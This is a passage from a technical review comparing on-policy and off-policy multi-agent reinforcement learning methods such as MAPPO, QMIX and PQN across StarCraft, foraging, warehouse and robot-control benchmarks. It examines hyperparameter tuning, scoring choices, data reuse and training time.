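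Changes to the value function's input may explain part of that improvement. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that a value function with access to the full state did substantially worse than IPPO's local one on several hard maps. Yu and colleagues found the two about equally good on SMAC after changing the input. SMAC's state describes the whole battle but leaves out facts about the individual agent, such as its identity and available actions. MAPPO did markedly worse on the harder maps when they trained it with this state alone, and adding the agent's own observation fixed the problem. Joining all the agents' observations also worked badly, especially in large teams, because the input became very long.

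### QMIX with better settings

If better settings could take MAPPO from 9% to 88% on a map, they might do the same for QMIX. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this because published rankings of QMIX's successors contradicted one another. QPLEX, for instance, had beaten QMIX in one paper and lost to it in another. They suspected that differences in code and settings were behind many of the reported gains, and tested these one at a time:

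- **Optimiser.** The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network. With eight games running in parallel, replacing the usual RMSProp with Adam raised QMIX's win rate on corridor by 100 points.
- **Exploration.** Letting the share of random actions fall over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate by 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Stretching the decline to a million steps made training collapse.
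- **Multi-step targets.** Using more of the recorded rewards in each target sped up learning, but a λ of 0.9 harmed it. They settled on 0.6.
- **Replay buffer.** A buffer of 20,000 episodes made learning unstable, so they kept the usual 5,000.

They also trained on 128 episodes at a time instead of 32. Using five seeds and 10 million steps, they searched for one group of settings on two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and applied it to nine hard maps, changing only the exploration on 6h_vs_8z, which was longer. This QMIX won an average of 94.3% of battles over the nine maps. The win rates that Yu and colleagues report on the same maps average 93.7% for MAPPO and 73.5% for QMIX, so better settings close the whole average gap on SMAC.

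The gap is largest on 6h_vs_8z, where the results depend heavily on the settings. All of these results come from runs of up to 10 million steps.

| Method | Source and settings | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 2020 manuscript | 9% |
| MAPPO | Yu and colleagues | 88% |
| IPPO | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 60% |
| IPPO | Yu and colleagues | 84% |
| QMIX | Yu and colleagues, standard inputs | 9% |
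| QMIX | Yu and colleagues, all observations added to the mixing network's input | 40% |
| QMIX | Hu and colleagues, before most changes | 0% |
| QMIX | Hu and colleagues, shared settings | 84% |
| QMIX | Hu and colleagues, settings tuned for this map | 93% |

The improved QMIX also reused its data less. In each training iteration, Hu and colleagues collected eight episodes in parallel and trained on 128. If each iteration took one gradient step, each episode was used 128/8 = 16 times on average, half the usual 32 and close to MAPPO's 15 on easy maps. Hu and colleagues also found that, for the same total number of samples, running fewer games in parallel gave better results because QMIX updated more often. They therefore chose eight games for speed, and a slower version with fewer games might need even fewer samples.

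### How fair was the comparison?

Yu and colleagues can reply that their QMIX was not a weak baseline. They checked that it matched or exceeded the results in its original paper, and on some maps it did far better than the published baseline. According to Hu and colleagues, QMIX had a 0% win rate on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z in the original SMAC study, but the QMIX that Yu and colleagues trained reached 84.4% and 82.8%. It already used Adam, the change that helped most on corridor in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

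However, Yu and colleagues did not tune the length of exploration, the use of multi-step targets or the number of episodes per gradient step, all of which Hu and colleagues changed. Yu and colleagues used 50,000 steps of exploration on every map, a tenth of what worked best on 6h_vs_8z. A larger search over the settings they did tune would not have found the improvements that came from changing the other three.

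The evidence from Hu and colleagues also has gaps. They didn't run MAPPO, and they caution against comparing their win rates directly with older ones because they used a newer version of StarCraft II than most earlier work. For the map-by-map tuning, they reported the best median win rate, which is a more generous score than the median of the last ten tests. The near tie between 94.3% and 93.7% is therefore only approximate.

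SMAC may also suit QMIX unusually well. Hu and colleagues argue that SMAC's reward is easy to divide among agents because most of it comes from damage that individual units inflict. In their tests, QMIX did slightly better than successors that relax its restriction on the team value. They didn't test football or Hanabi, so it's unclear whether better settings would also improve QMIX's results there.

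A stronger QMIX weakens the claim that MAPPO is better on SMAC, but not Yu and colleagues' main claim, which is only that well-tuned PPO can perform about as well as off-policy methods on the same number of steps.

### Two benchmarks with different answers

Papoudakis and colleagues designed their SMAC experiments differently from Yu and colleagues, which explains part of the disagreement.

| | Yu and colleagues | Papoudakis and colleagues |
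|---|---|---|
| Steps | Up to 10 million for MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX | 40 million on-policy, 4 million off-policy |
| Maps | 23 | 5 |
| Choice of settings | For each map | On 3s5z, then reused for the other four |
| PPO's passes over each batch | 5 to 15 | 4 |
| Input to MAPPO's value function | State and the agent's own observation | State and the agent's identity |
| Win rate reported | Median of the last ten tests | Best of 41 tests |

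Step budgets alone can't explain the results, because PPO did worse in the study that gave it more data. On MMM2, Papoudakis and colleagues reported a 73% win rate for MAPPO after 40 million steps, while Yu and colleagues reported 90.6% after at most 10 million. IPPO won 15% of games in the first study and 86.7% in the second. QMIX hardly differed, at 89% and 87.5%. The tenfold step allowance may therefore have compensated partly for PPO settings that suited SMAC poorly, as well as for a lack of samples.

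Tuning on a single map is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On 3s5z, the map Papoudakis and colleagues tuned on, their IPPO won only 17% of games, while Yu and colleagues' IPPO won 96.9%. The richer input to the value function can't explain this difference, because IPPO doesn't use central information. Other details also differed, including the number of passes over each batch and the range of settings searched.

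The two studies also measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured what each method achieves with the same amount of data, which is what a researcher with a slow simulator needs to know. The tenfold allowance is more relevant to a researcher with a fast simulator.

The comparison also depends on the choice of tasks. In the nine-algorithm benchmark, off-policy methods failed most clearly in the warehouse, where rewards are sparse. Yu and colleagues had no warehouse or foraging tasks, and in football they used a reward that gives frequent feedback, so their results can't show whether PPO needs more steps than Q-learning when rewards are sparse. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* later gave every algorithm the same number of steps in both the warehouse and foraging environments.

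## What have later benchmarks found on harder and more varied tasks?

Later studies have compared on-policy and off-policy methods on warehouse and foraging tasks after the same number of steps, which neither Papoudakis and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues did. After the same number of steps, on-policy methods have mostly done better on large maps with rare rewards. Off-policy methods have learned faster in continuous robot control and in StarCraft battles with random armies. This division is rough, because algorithms of the same kind often differ as much as the two kinds do.

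### Eleven algorithms with equal steps

The broadest of these studies is *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues trained eleven algorithms on 21 cooperative tasks without opponents. The tasks came from foraging (LBF), the warehouse (RWARE), Overcooked, the MPE task Spread, Pressure Plate and three games in which the agents see images. Pressure Plate is a set of locked rooms where a door opens only while the right agent stands on its plate. In the first image-based game, Pistonball, a row of pistons rolls a ball to the left wall. In Cooperative Pong, two paddles keep a ball in play, and in Entombed Cooperative, two players work their way down a maze.

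The on-policy methods were MAPPO, MAA2C, COMA, HAPPO and MAT-DEC, a variant of PPO with a transformer network as its value function. The off-policy methods were QMIX, QPLEX and four that encourage exploration: CDS, EMC, MASER and EOI. EOI fits the off-policy label poorly, because it extends MAA2C and its buffer holds only the ten episodes it trains on.

Every algorithm had the same number of steps on a given task, and the researchers planned five seeds for each. MAPPO's average score was higher than QMIX's on 14 of the 21 tasks, though a few of those differences were too small to matter. The table shows some of the tasks where the algorithms' scores differed. Higher scores are better on every task, including those where all scores are negative.

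| Task | Steps | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBF 2s-8x8-3p-2f | 10 million | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| LBF 2s-12x12-2p-2f | 10 million | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| LBF 7s-30x30-7p-4f | 10 million | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| RWARE Tiny 4p, hard | 40 million | 6.87 | 17.10 | 0.00 | 11.73 |
| Spread, 4 agents | 10 million | −1,190 | −971 | −1,278 | −767 |
| Spread, 5 agents | 10 million | −2,312 | −1,910 | −2,531 | −1,801 |
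| Spread, 8 agents | 10 million | −5,962 | −5,926 | −6,414 | −13,260 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | 20 million | −547 | −494 | −3,462 | −5,184 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 40 million | 286.80 | 280.00 | 0.00 | 86.67 |
| Cooperative Pong | 5 million | −0.33 | 13.22 | 199.57 | 197.78 |

### Foraging and the warehouse

In the foraging task 7s-30x30-7p-4f, seven agents that can each see seven squares in every direction look for four food items on a 30-by-30 grid. On the three grids of 20 by 20 or larger, the on-policy methods MAA2C and MAPPO collected 52% to 78% and 41% to 57% of the food, respectively. The off-policy methods QMIX and QPLEX never collected more than 6%. In 2021 the on-policy methods also did better on large foraging grids, but they had ten times as much data as the off-policy methods, while here both had the same amount.

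On smaller grids, the ranking of the algorithms changes from task to task. QMIX scored 0.94 on an 8-by-8 grid and 0.00 on a 9-by-9 grid with the same number of agents and food items. QPLEX averaged 0.60 on the 9-by-9 grid with a spread of 0.49, which is what three perfect runs and two complete failures would produce. In each run on these tasks, the agents either discover cooperation or don't, so the average mainly reflects the number of runs in which they happened to discover it early.

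The warehouse results help answer whether QMIX failed there in the 2021 benchmark because it had only 4 million steps. With 40 million steps, QMIX still scored 0.01 or less on all three "hard" versions of the warehouse. Two other off-policy methods did learn. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, QPLEX delivered about 12 shelves per episode and CDS, which adds exploration rewards to QPLEX, delivered 27. MAPPO delivered 17, HAPPO 24 and MAT-DEC 28. So a replay buffer doesn't prevent learning from rare rewards, and QMIX's failure must have a narrower cause.

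Papadopoulos and colleagues dispute the 2021 explanation that value decomposition needs frequent rewards, citing QPLEX's warehouse score and successes on small foraging grids and on Pressure Plate with four agents. The Pressure Plate example is weak because, by their own description, agents get a reward at every step based on their distance from their plates.

### Spread and the image games

QPLEX had the best score on Spread with four agents and the second best, behind CDS, with five. With eight agents it had the worst score of the eleven methods. Its scores there had a spread of 6,200 across runs, against 66 or less for MAA2C, MAPPO and QMIX, so some runs probably collapsed. Li and colleagues also saw QPLEX become unstable on StarCraft maps.

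QPLEX's lead with four agents may come partly from sharing one network among agents, which often helps. According to the published settings, QPLEX did this on the four- and five-agent tasks, while MAPPO, MAA2C, QMIX and COMA trained a separate network for each agent.

Methods that use replay had their clearest advantage in Cooperative Pong. The two paddles each earn about 0.11 points for every step the ball stays in play, for up to 900 steps, so a perfect game is worth about 200. QMIX, QPLEX, CDS and EMC all scored above 196. Among the on-policy methods, MAPPO scored 13 and MAA2C slightly below zero, but MAT-DEC scored exactly 200.

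The number of gradient steps may matter more here than the age of the data. With the default settings, MAA2C takes one gradient step for every ten games played, MAPPO four, QMIX ten and MAT-DEC fifteen, and the scores rise in the same order. This can't be a general rule, since MAA2C did best on the large foraging grids with the fewest updates. MAT-DEC also has a different network, which may explain part of its score. Still, the pattern suggests that MAPPO, at four epochs, may have learned too little from each batch in a game where 5 million steps amount to only a few thousand full-length matches.

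The other two image games provide little basis for comparing the two kinds of method. On Pistonball, the four methods in the table all scored about 991. On Entombed Cooperative, QMIX scored 8.00 and MAPPO 6.61, but the researchers judged that no algorithm had found an effective policy.

These games also didn't test learning from raw images, because a frozen image network, trained beforehand on other data, turned each picture into 512 numbers for the agents to learn from. When the researchers trained an image network from scratch with MAA2C on Pistonball, the score fell from 991 to 847 and training took 16 days, up from less than 5.

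### Training times

The study also timed every run, which earlier comparisons of this kind had not done. The table gives average hours per run.

| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBF | 1 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| RWARE | 9 | 12 | 46 | 65 |
| Spread | 2 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Pressure Plate | 4 | 7 | 22 | 38 |
| Overcooked | 19 | 28 | 86 | 123 |
| Pistonball | 111 | 109 | 55 | 100 |
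| Cooperative Pong | 68 | 37 | 39 | 89 |
| Entombed Cooperative | 106 | 101 | 28 | 62 |

On the five groups of tasks without images, QMIX took about three to five times as long as MAPPO for the same number of steps, partly because the default settings run ten environments at once for MAPPO and one for QMIX. On Pistonball and Entombed Cooperative, MAPPO took two to four times as long as QMIX. On Cooperative Pong, they took about the same time.

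On the large foraging grids, MAA2C was better and faster. In Cooperative Pong, QMIX reached a nearly perfect score in the time MAPPO needed to reach 13. Neither result involves a trade-off between environment steps and training hours.

### Default settings and best-policy scores

The researchers did little tuning. They kept the software's default settings for MAPPO, MAA2C, COMA and QMIX, and for the other seven algorithms they used the settings that the original papers recommend for hard tasks. They justify this by saying that preliminary tests showed no significant differences. The results therefore show how well each algorithm's usual settings carry over to new tasks, which is useful to someone running the software as downloaded, but they may reveal little about what each algorithm can do when tuned.

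QMIX probably suffers most from this, because by default it explores for only 50,000 steps, as in Yu and colleagues' football runs. That is half a percent of a foraging run and about a tenth of a percent of a warehouse run. On a 30-by-30 grid, a team may well not have found any food by then. Hu and colleagues had already found that longer exploration can help QMIX on hard SMAC maps. QPLEX explores for four times as long by default and learned in the warehouse, though its mixing network also differs from QMIX's.

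Scoring also affects the ranking. The main score for each seed comes from the best policy in the last stretch of tests rather than the average over that stretch, which favours unstable methods. If a stretch contains 50 tests whose results vary randomly around a steady level, the best result is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above that level. A method that averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10 would therefore score about 72 and beat a method that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 2, which would score about 64.

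Like the win rates that Yu and colleagues reported, these scores also don't show how many steps each method needed.

Some entries also appear to come from fewer than five runs. QPLEX's score in Cramped Room is 86.67 with a standard deviation of 122.57, which is exactly what one run at 260 and two at zero would give. QMIX's result on another Overcooked layout, 300 with a standard deviation of 300, matches one run at 600 and one at zero. Five runs that each scored either zero or the same positive value couldn't produce either result. MAT-DEC's leading score in the tiny warehouse similarly looks like the average of two good runs and one failure, so its small margin over CDS isn't meaningful.

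### StarCraft battles that agents can't memorise

By 2022, the best methods won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. Ellis, Cook and colleagues, who built *SMACv2*, suspected that the maps were less demanding than they seemed. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that saw only their own identity and the number of steps since the battle began, so the agents could only repeat a fixed sequence of moves.

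On four maps, including 3s5z, the blind MAPPO agents did as well as agents with normal observations. Blind QMIX agents also did well on some maps that the blind MAPPO agents did not solve, such as 2c_vs_64zg. The only maps that neither solved were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m. In a second test, a network predicted QMIX's estimate of the team value from the step number alone, with an error of only 5% to 10% for most of a battle.

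Comparisons on the other SMAC maps may therefore partly measure how fast a method memorises a good sequence of actions. In SMACv2, which randomises the battles, blind agents learned no good policy on any map.

Ellis and colleagues then trained several methods for 10 million steps with three seeds, using the QMIX code that Hu and colleagues had improved. QMIX was generally ahead of MAPPO and learned from fewer samples. Its lead was wide on two maps with armies of Protoss, one of the game's three races, but the two methods ended at similar win rates on most maps. MAPPO was still improving when training stopped on several of the larger maps, so a longer run might have reversed some results. IPPO did almost exactly as well as MAPPO, and QPLEX did worse than QMIX, especially with 20 agents.

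Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) repeated part of this comparison in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained on five SMACv2 maps for 10 million steps with at least three seeds, and reported median win rates.

| SMACv2 map | MAPPO | HAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 56.2% | 57.5% | 65.6% |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 53.1% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 40.6% | 42.5% | 34.4% |
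| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 37.5% | 28.4% | 40.6% |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 29.7% | 16.2% | 25.0% |

QMIX leads MAPPO on three maps and trails on two, by 3 to 9 points each time. Standard deviations of up to 7 points make most of these gaps uncertain.

Zhong and colleagues also trained MAPPO and QMIX for up to four times as many steps on the hardest of the original SMAC maps. On 6h_vs_8z, Yu and colleagues' QMIX had won 9.4% of battles within 10 million steps. After 40 million steps, QMIX won 92.2% and MAPPO won 85.0%. Zhong and colleagues used Yu and colleagues' code, so the extra steps may account for much of the change. On this map at least, the off-policy method needed more data.

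Matsunaga, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, proposed a change to PPO that treats the agents as if they chose their actions one after another, each with an estimate of what the earlier ones will do. They trained their on-policy method, ACPPO, on five SMACv2 maps with five seeds. QMIX had a higher average return than HAPPO on all five maps. ACPPO was ahead of QMIX on three, by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a scale where a perfect battle earns about 20, but these leads are about the size of the standard errors. They describe ACPPO as the only on-policy method in their tests that could compete with QMIX. They also tried QMIX in the warehouse, where it again learned nothing useful.

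### Continuous control

In the tasks so far, agents pick from a short list of actions, but controlling a robot's joints means choosing forces that can take any value within a range. Q-learning can't compare infinitely many actions, so off-policy methods for tasks with continuous forces train a policy network as well as a critic, as MADDPG does. The most successful ones build on TD3, a single-agent method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation.

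Multi-agent MuJoCo, the standard benchmark, divides a simulated robot among several agents, for example one per leg, and rewards the whole team for moving forward. Zhong and colleagues used it to compare HAPPO with HATD3, which combines TD3 with HAPPO's method of updating agents one after another. HATD3 generally earned higher returns across five robots, with at least three seeds each.

They also ran three MPE tasks with continuous actions, giving off-policy methods 5 million steps and on-policy methods 10 million. The off-policy methods converged with far fewer samples on every task. Their smaller budget put them at a disadvantage, which strengthens the finding. However, these tasks are simple, and Li and colleagues found that off-policy methods fell behind on Spread once there were more than three agents.

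A harder test used a humanoid robot with 17 agents, each controlling a different part of the body. MAPPO, whose agents shared one network, learned nothing, while the robot learned to walk with both HATD3 and HAPPO. HAPPO is also on-policy, so MAPPO's failure probably came from sharing one network across 17 different body parts rather than from discarding old data.

Matsunaga and colleagues saw a similar gap in 2026, using a newer version of the simulator. Returns on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, were much higher in their off-policy experiments than in their on-policy ones. They attributed this to the reuse of old data, and noted that earlier researchers had reported the same gap for single agents. They ran the two sets of experiments separately, each to test their own method against others of the same kind, so this is not a controlled comparison.

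Continuous actions may also make old data more useful. Forces have a natural order, unlike the discrete actions that Li and colleagues studied, so a critic trained on a push of 0.5 can give a reasonable estimate for a push of 0.6.

The off-policy advantage can disappear when simulation is very fast. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy methods on 50 manipulation and 20 walking tasks, training one policy on many tasks at once in a simulator that runs on a graphics processor. Off-policy methods struggled to match the final performance of on-policy ones. These experiments involved no teams, but they show that the usual ranking in robot control depends on how many steps a researcher can run.

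### Opponents and conflicting interests

Few recent benchmarks outside pure cooperation compare on-policy and off-policy methods directly. *SocialJax* (2025) comes closest, with games in which each agent has its own reward and what benefits one agent can harm the group. VDN, which is off-policy, did better than on-policy IPPO with individual rewards in several games, including Coins and versions of Commons Harvest, but did poorly in the harder dilemmas. However, VDN learns a value for the whole team, while each of these IPPO agents maximizes its own reward. In games where selfishness hurts everyone, this difference alone could explain VDN's lead, without any benefit from replay.

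Results on *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, somewhat favour on-policy methods. MAPPO and IPPO were strong in most scenarios, with IPPO ahead in three, and QMIX did better than IQL.

*Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) compares MAPPO, IPPO and PQN, a Q-learning method, over a billion steps each in a cooperative survival game. This is a hundred times the budget of most SMAC studies, but the simulator is fast enough for IPPO with three agents to run 250 million steps in 52 minutes. PQN learns from many parallel environments and has no replay buffer, so the comparison tests Q-learning against PPO without testing replayed data against fresh data.

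*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) introduced a contest between two teams of five, with a healer, a tank and three other roles. The only reward comes at the end of a game, for winning or losing. After 40 million steps, the strongest baseline, independent PPO (IPPO) with memory, lost to all three scripted opponents. After 250 million, it won 579 of 600 games against them. The longer run took about four hours on one graphics card, at a million steps per minute. Stopping at 40 million steps, the largest budget in the 2021 benchmark, would have made IPPO look unable to play this game.

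### Which tasks favour which kind

| Kind of task | Usually ahead after equal steps | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Large maps with rare rewards | On-policy: MAA2C, MAPPO, HAPPO | QPLEX and CDS learned in the tiny warehouse |
| StarCraft battles with random armies | Off-policy: QMIX, by a little | MAPPO led on some Zerg maps and was still improving on large ones |
| Continuous robot control | Off-policy: HATD3 and its relatives | On-policy methods won on many robot tasks at once with massively parallel simulation |
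| Image games | No clear winner | QMIX beat MAPPO at Pong, but so did MAT-DEC |
| Spread | Depends on team size | QPLEX was best with four agents and worst with eight |

The continuous-control result is the best supported. Two research groups reported it for multi-agent teams, it agrees with a long record of single-agent results, and there is a plausible explanation for it. But neither group set out to measure how many steps on-policy and off-policy methods need to reach the same return.

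The result for large maps is less certain than the size of the gaps suggests. Larger foraging grids also had more agents, so the effects of rare rewards and team size can't be separated. QMIX failed in the warehouse in studies from 2021, 2025 and 2026, but these results are not independent. The 2025 study kept the default settings of the software released with the 2021 benchmark, and Matsunaga and colleagues also took their warehouse settings from that benchmark. If those settings make QMIX stop exploring too early, all three studies would show the same failure. A single run of QMIX with longer exploration on the same warehouse would test this with little compute.

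## Does a method that needs more samples also take longer to train?

A method that needs ten times as many environment steps may take nearly ten times as long to train, or hardly any longer, depending on whether the computer spends most of its time running the simulator or updating the networks. A method that reuses its data can even take longer to train than one that doesn't. In the comparison of eleven algorithms in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), QMIX, which reuses its data, took about three to five times as long as MAPPO for the same number of steps on the tasks without images.

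### Simulating, acting and updating

Training repeats three jobs. The simulator advances the world, the networks choose the agents' actions, and the algorithm updates the networks, one gradient step at a time. If the jobs take turns, the total is

time = steps / simulator speed + updates × time per update

Simulator speed here means the environment steps per second that the training program gets, counting the time the networks take to choose actions.

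On the MPE tasks in the 2021 nine-algorithm benchmark, IA2C had 20 million environment steps and QMIX had 2 million, but both took 80,000 gradient steps with the default settings. If each gradient step takes 10 milliseconds, updating takes 800 seconds for either method.

| Simulator speed | QMIX, 2 million steps | IA2C, 20 million steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps per second | 1.6 hours | 14.1 hours | 8.8 |
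| 22,500 steps per second | 15 minutes | 28 minutes | 1.9 |
| 100,000 steps per second | 14 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.2 |

The lowest speed is about what the researchers measured for SMAC's corridor battle on one laptop core. The extra 18 million steps take 12.5 hours at that speed and only three minutes at the highest.

Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can take different amounts of time, because the time per update varies. Matsunaga and colleagues trained four on-policy methods for 5 million steps on RWARE, using one graphics card. With 12 agents, MAPPO took 16 hours, while HAPPO, which updates its agents one after another, took 82 hours.

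### How parallel copies dilute replayed data

Running more copies of the simulator at once produces more steps per second. If one copy produces 500 and the copies don't slow one another down, eight produce 4,000. The networks can also choose actions for all the copies in one batch, which a graphics processor does efficiently.

PPO benefits directly from extra copies of the environment, because it reuses its data the same number of times however many copies filled the batch. Researchers can use the extra copies to collect larger batches or to shorten the stretch of play in each copy. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reports that, for the same amount of data, adding copies works better for PPO than lengthening the stretches.

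Q-learning with a replay buffer has a problem that PPO avoids. In the usual SMAC set-up, every copy plays one episode, the episodes go into the buffer, and the algorithm takes one gradient step on 32 stored episodes. The reuse is then

reuse = 32 × updates per round / number of copies

The table covers a run of 2 million steps, or 40,000 battles of 50 steps each. It assumes that each copy runs 500 steps per second and each update takes 20 milliseconds.

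| Copies | Simulation time | Total updates at one per round | Reuse at one per round | Updates per round for a reuse of 32 | Total time at a reuse of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 minutes | 40,000 | 32 | 1 | 80 minutes |
| 8 | 8 minutes | 5,000 | 4 | 8 | 22 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4 seconds | 40 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 13 minutes |

With 1,000 copies and one update per round, the run contains 40 gradient steps, far too few to learn a battle. New episodes replace the entire 5,000-episode buffer every five rounds, and about 97% of episodes are never used in a gradient step.

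Keeping the reuse at 32 fixes the learning but wastes most of the hardware's speed. The simulator runs a thousand times faster, but the run is only six times shorter because the 40,000 updates still take 800 seconds. The updates must run in sequence because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced.

Bigger batches increase reuse up to a point. The QMIX baseline in *MA-JEPA* (2026) runs eight copies and trains on 128 episodes at a time, as Hu and colleagues did, which gives a reuse of 16 if each round has one gradient step. With 1,000 copies, each update would need a batch of 32,000 episodes to restore a reuse of 32. The buffer holds less than a sixth of that, and the run would still have only 40 updates.

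Another option is to train the networks continuously in one process while other processes run the simulator. The run then takes about as long as the slower of the two jobs, rather than their sum. But if the simulator produces samples faster than the networks can train on them, each sample is again reused less. Ape-X, a single-agent system of this kind, struggled to master the simple Atari game Pong within 200 million frames.

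In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, a multi-task PPO processed 200 million frames of simulated robot manipulation in about 22 minutes, while the off-policy method SAC (soft actor-critic) needed 12 hours and had a much lower success rate. The paper's explanation is that traditional off-policy methods need at least one gradient step per environment step to stay stable, so they can't make use of large amounts of new data.

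### The buffer on the graphics card

Training runs fastest when the simulator, the networks and the data all stay on one graphics card, because copying between the card and main memory takes time. A replay buffer then competes for the card's limited memory. Its observations alone need

memory = stored steps × agents × numbers per observation × 4 bytes

In Craftax, the single-agent survival game behind Multi-Agent Craftax, an observation has about 8,000 numbers. A buffer of a million steps would take 32 gigabytes for one agent and 128 for four agents with observations of that size. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) noted in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that on SMAX, a buffer can fill the memory of a typical 10-gigabyte graphics card once the team has 20 agents.

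On-policy methods can run short of memory too. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, the MAPPO runs had to use fewer parallel environments than the IPPO runs to fit in GPU memory. But PPO's batch shrinks with fewer environments or shorter rollouts, and PPO never needs to keep old data.

### PPO and Q-learning in JaxMARL

In 2023, *JaxMARL* timed on-policy and off-policy methods with the simulator and the training on the same GPU. The on-policy method was PPO (MAPPO in most environments, IPPO in Overcooked), and the off-policy method was Q-learning (QMIX on SMAX, VDN elsewhere).

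| Environment | PPO, minutes per run | Q-learning, minutes per run | Copies, PPO | Copies, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAX | 10 | 60 | 64 | 16 |
| Overcooked | 1 | 10 | 64 | 32 |
| MPE | 1.5 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Hanabi | 450 | – | 1,024 | – |

The SMAX runs are the easiest to interpret because both methods ran for 10 million steps. With the listed settings, PPO collects 128 steps in each of 64 copies of the environment, then makes two passes over the data, each split into two mini-batches, for a total of about 4,900 gradient steps. Q-learning collects 128 steps in each of 16 copies, then takes eight gradient steps, for a total of about 39,000. If its batch of 32 means 32 stored stretches of play, each update covers 4,096 steps, the same as a PPO mini-batch. In that case, Q-learning did eight times as much updating as PPO and took six times as long, which is roughly what the formula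 predicts when simulation takes little time.

On MPE, training times are close, although Q-learning had twice as many steps. It took only one gradient step per round there, with a sample reuse of 4.

For Overcooked, the settings list 5 million steps for PPO and 100,000 for Q-learning. If both figures are correct, Q-learning took fewer gradient steps than PPO but needed ten times as long to train. The 100,000 may be a misprint.

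There is no Q-learning time for Hanabi because the replay buffer would have taken up too much GPU memory. The developers left the two SMAX maps with more than ten units out of the comparison for the same reason. PPO trained for ten billion steps on Hanabi, a thousand times as many as on SMAX, but took only 45 times as long.

PPO also had a clear lead over Q-learning in the combined scores when the developers trained ten seeds per task on nine SMAX maps, five Overcooked kitchens and two MPE tasks. They traced the difference in speed to the dilution described above. Adding copies soon upsets the best balance between sampling and updating, so Q-learning had to run with fewer copies. Extra updates per round could make up for more copies, but they take computing time.

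Q-learning still ran much faster on the graphics card. A run on the MPE Spread task took 130 seconds, compared with more than an hour in PyMARL, older software that simulates on ordinary processors. The card speeds up PPO even more.

### Q-learning without a replay buffer

Gallici and colleagues proposed removing the buffer. Their method, the parallelised Q-network or PQN, collects data much as PPO does:

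1. Many copies of the environment run for a few steps. Agents mostly take the action with the highest Q and sometimes a random one.
2. The algorithm computes a target for every recorded step, working backwards from the last one.
3. It makes one or more passes over the batch in mini-batches, moving Q towards the targets.
4. It discards the batch and starts again.

The target mixes recorded rewards with the network's own estimates:

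target = r + γ × ( λ × next step's target + (1 − λ) × highest Q at the next step )

Suppose the reward is 0.5, γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.65, the value that worked best in their Atari tests. If the next step's target is 7 and the highest Q-value at that step is 6, the current step's target is 0.5 + 0.99 × (0.65 × 7 + 0.35 × 6), or about 7.08.

PQN has no target network either. Q-learning normally needs these aids because its estimates can otherwise grow without limit, partly because a different policy collected the data and partly because the network is nonlinear. PQN instead uses layer normalisation, which rescales a hidden layer's outputs so that their overall size never exceeds a fixed bound, whatever the data. Gallici and colleagues proved that the nonlinear contribution to this instability shrinks towards zero as the layer gets wider. A small penalty on the weights can cancel what remains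 of the off-policy contribution, so a wide enough network converges even on off-policy data. In their experiments, layer normalisation was enough by itself except on a small problem that other researchers had designed to make Q-learning diverge.

The team version of PQN combines it with VDN and was tested with ten seeds per task. On SMAX, it beat MAPPO and QMIX across the nine most popular maps. It learned to coordinate even in the hardest scenarios in about 10 minutes, while QMIX took an hour. In Overcooked, it did better than both PPO and a version of VDN with a replay buffer. In two-player Hanabi, it averaged 24 points and needed significantly fewer samples than MAPPO.

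In a single-agent Atari experiment, adding a standard replay buffer of a million steps to PQN left the final score unchanged but made training take about six times as long. Gallici and colleagues suspect the slowdown came from constantly fetching random entries from about 30 gigabytes of data.

Later results for teams are more mixed. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxRobotarium*, compared PQN, QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO on eight tasks for small wheeled robots, training five policies per method. PQN used 256 copies and QMIX used 8. No method won overall. In their table, QMIX earned a higher reward than PQN on at least five of the eight tasks, sometimes by a small margin, although Jain and colleagues describe PQN as equal to QMIX or better with one notable exception. In that task, robots unload material from two depots, and PQN left 65 units behind while QMIX left 4. PQN's clearest win was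 in the warehouse task, where it made 1.7 deliveries per episode to QMIX's 0.9.

PQN has features of both classes. Gallici and colleagues call it off-policy because the agents explore with some random actions while the target assumes the best ones. Its use of data is on-policy, since every batch comes from the current network and is then discarded. PQN's speed is therefore little evidence for replay, but it suggests that much of Q-learning's slowness on a graphics card came from the replay buffer rather than from learning values.

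### Fast methods that keep the buffer

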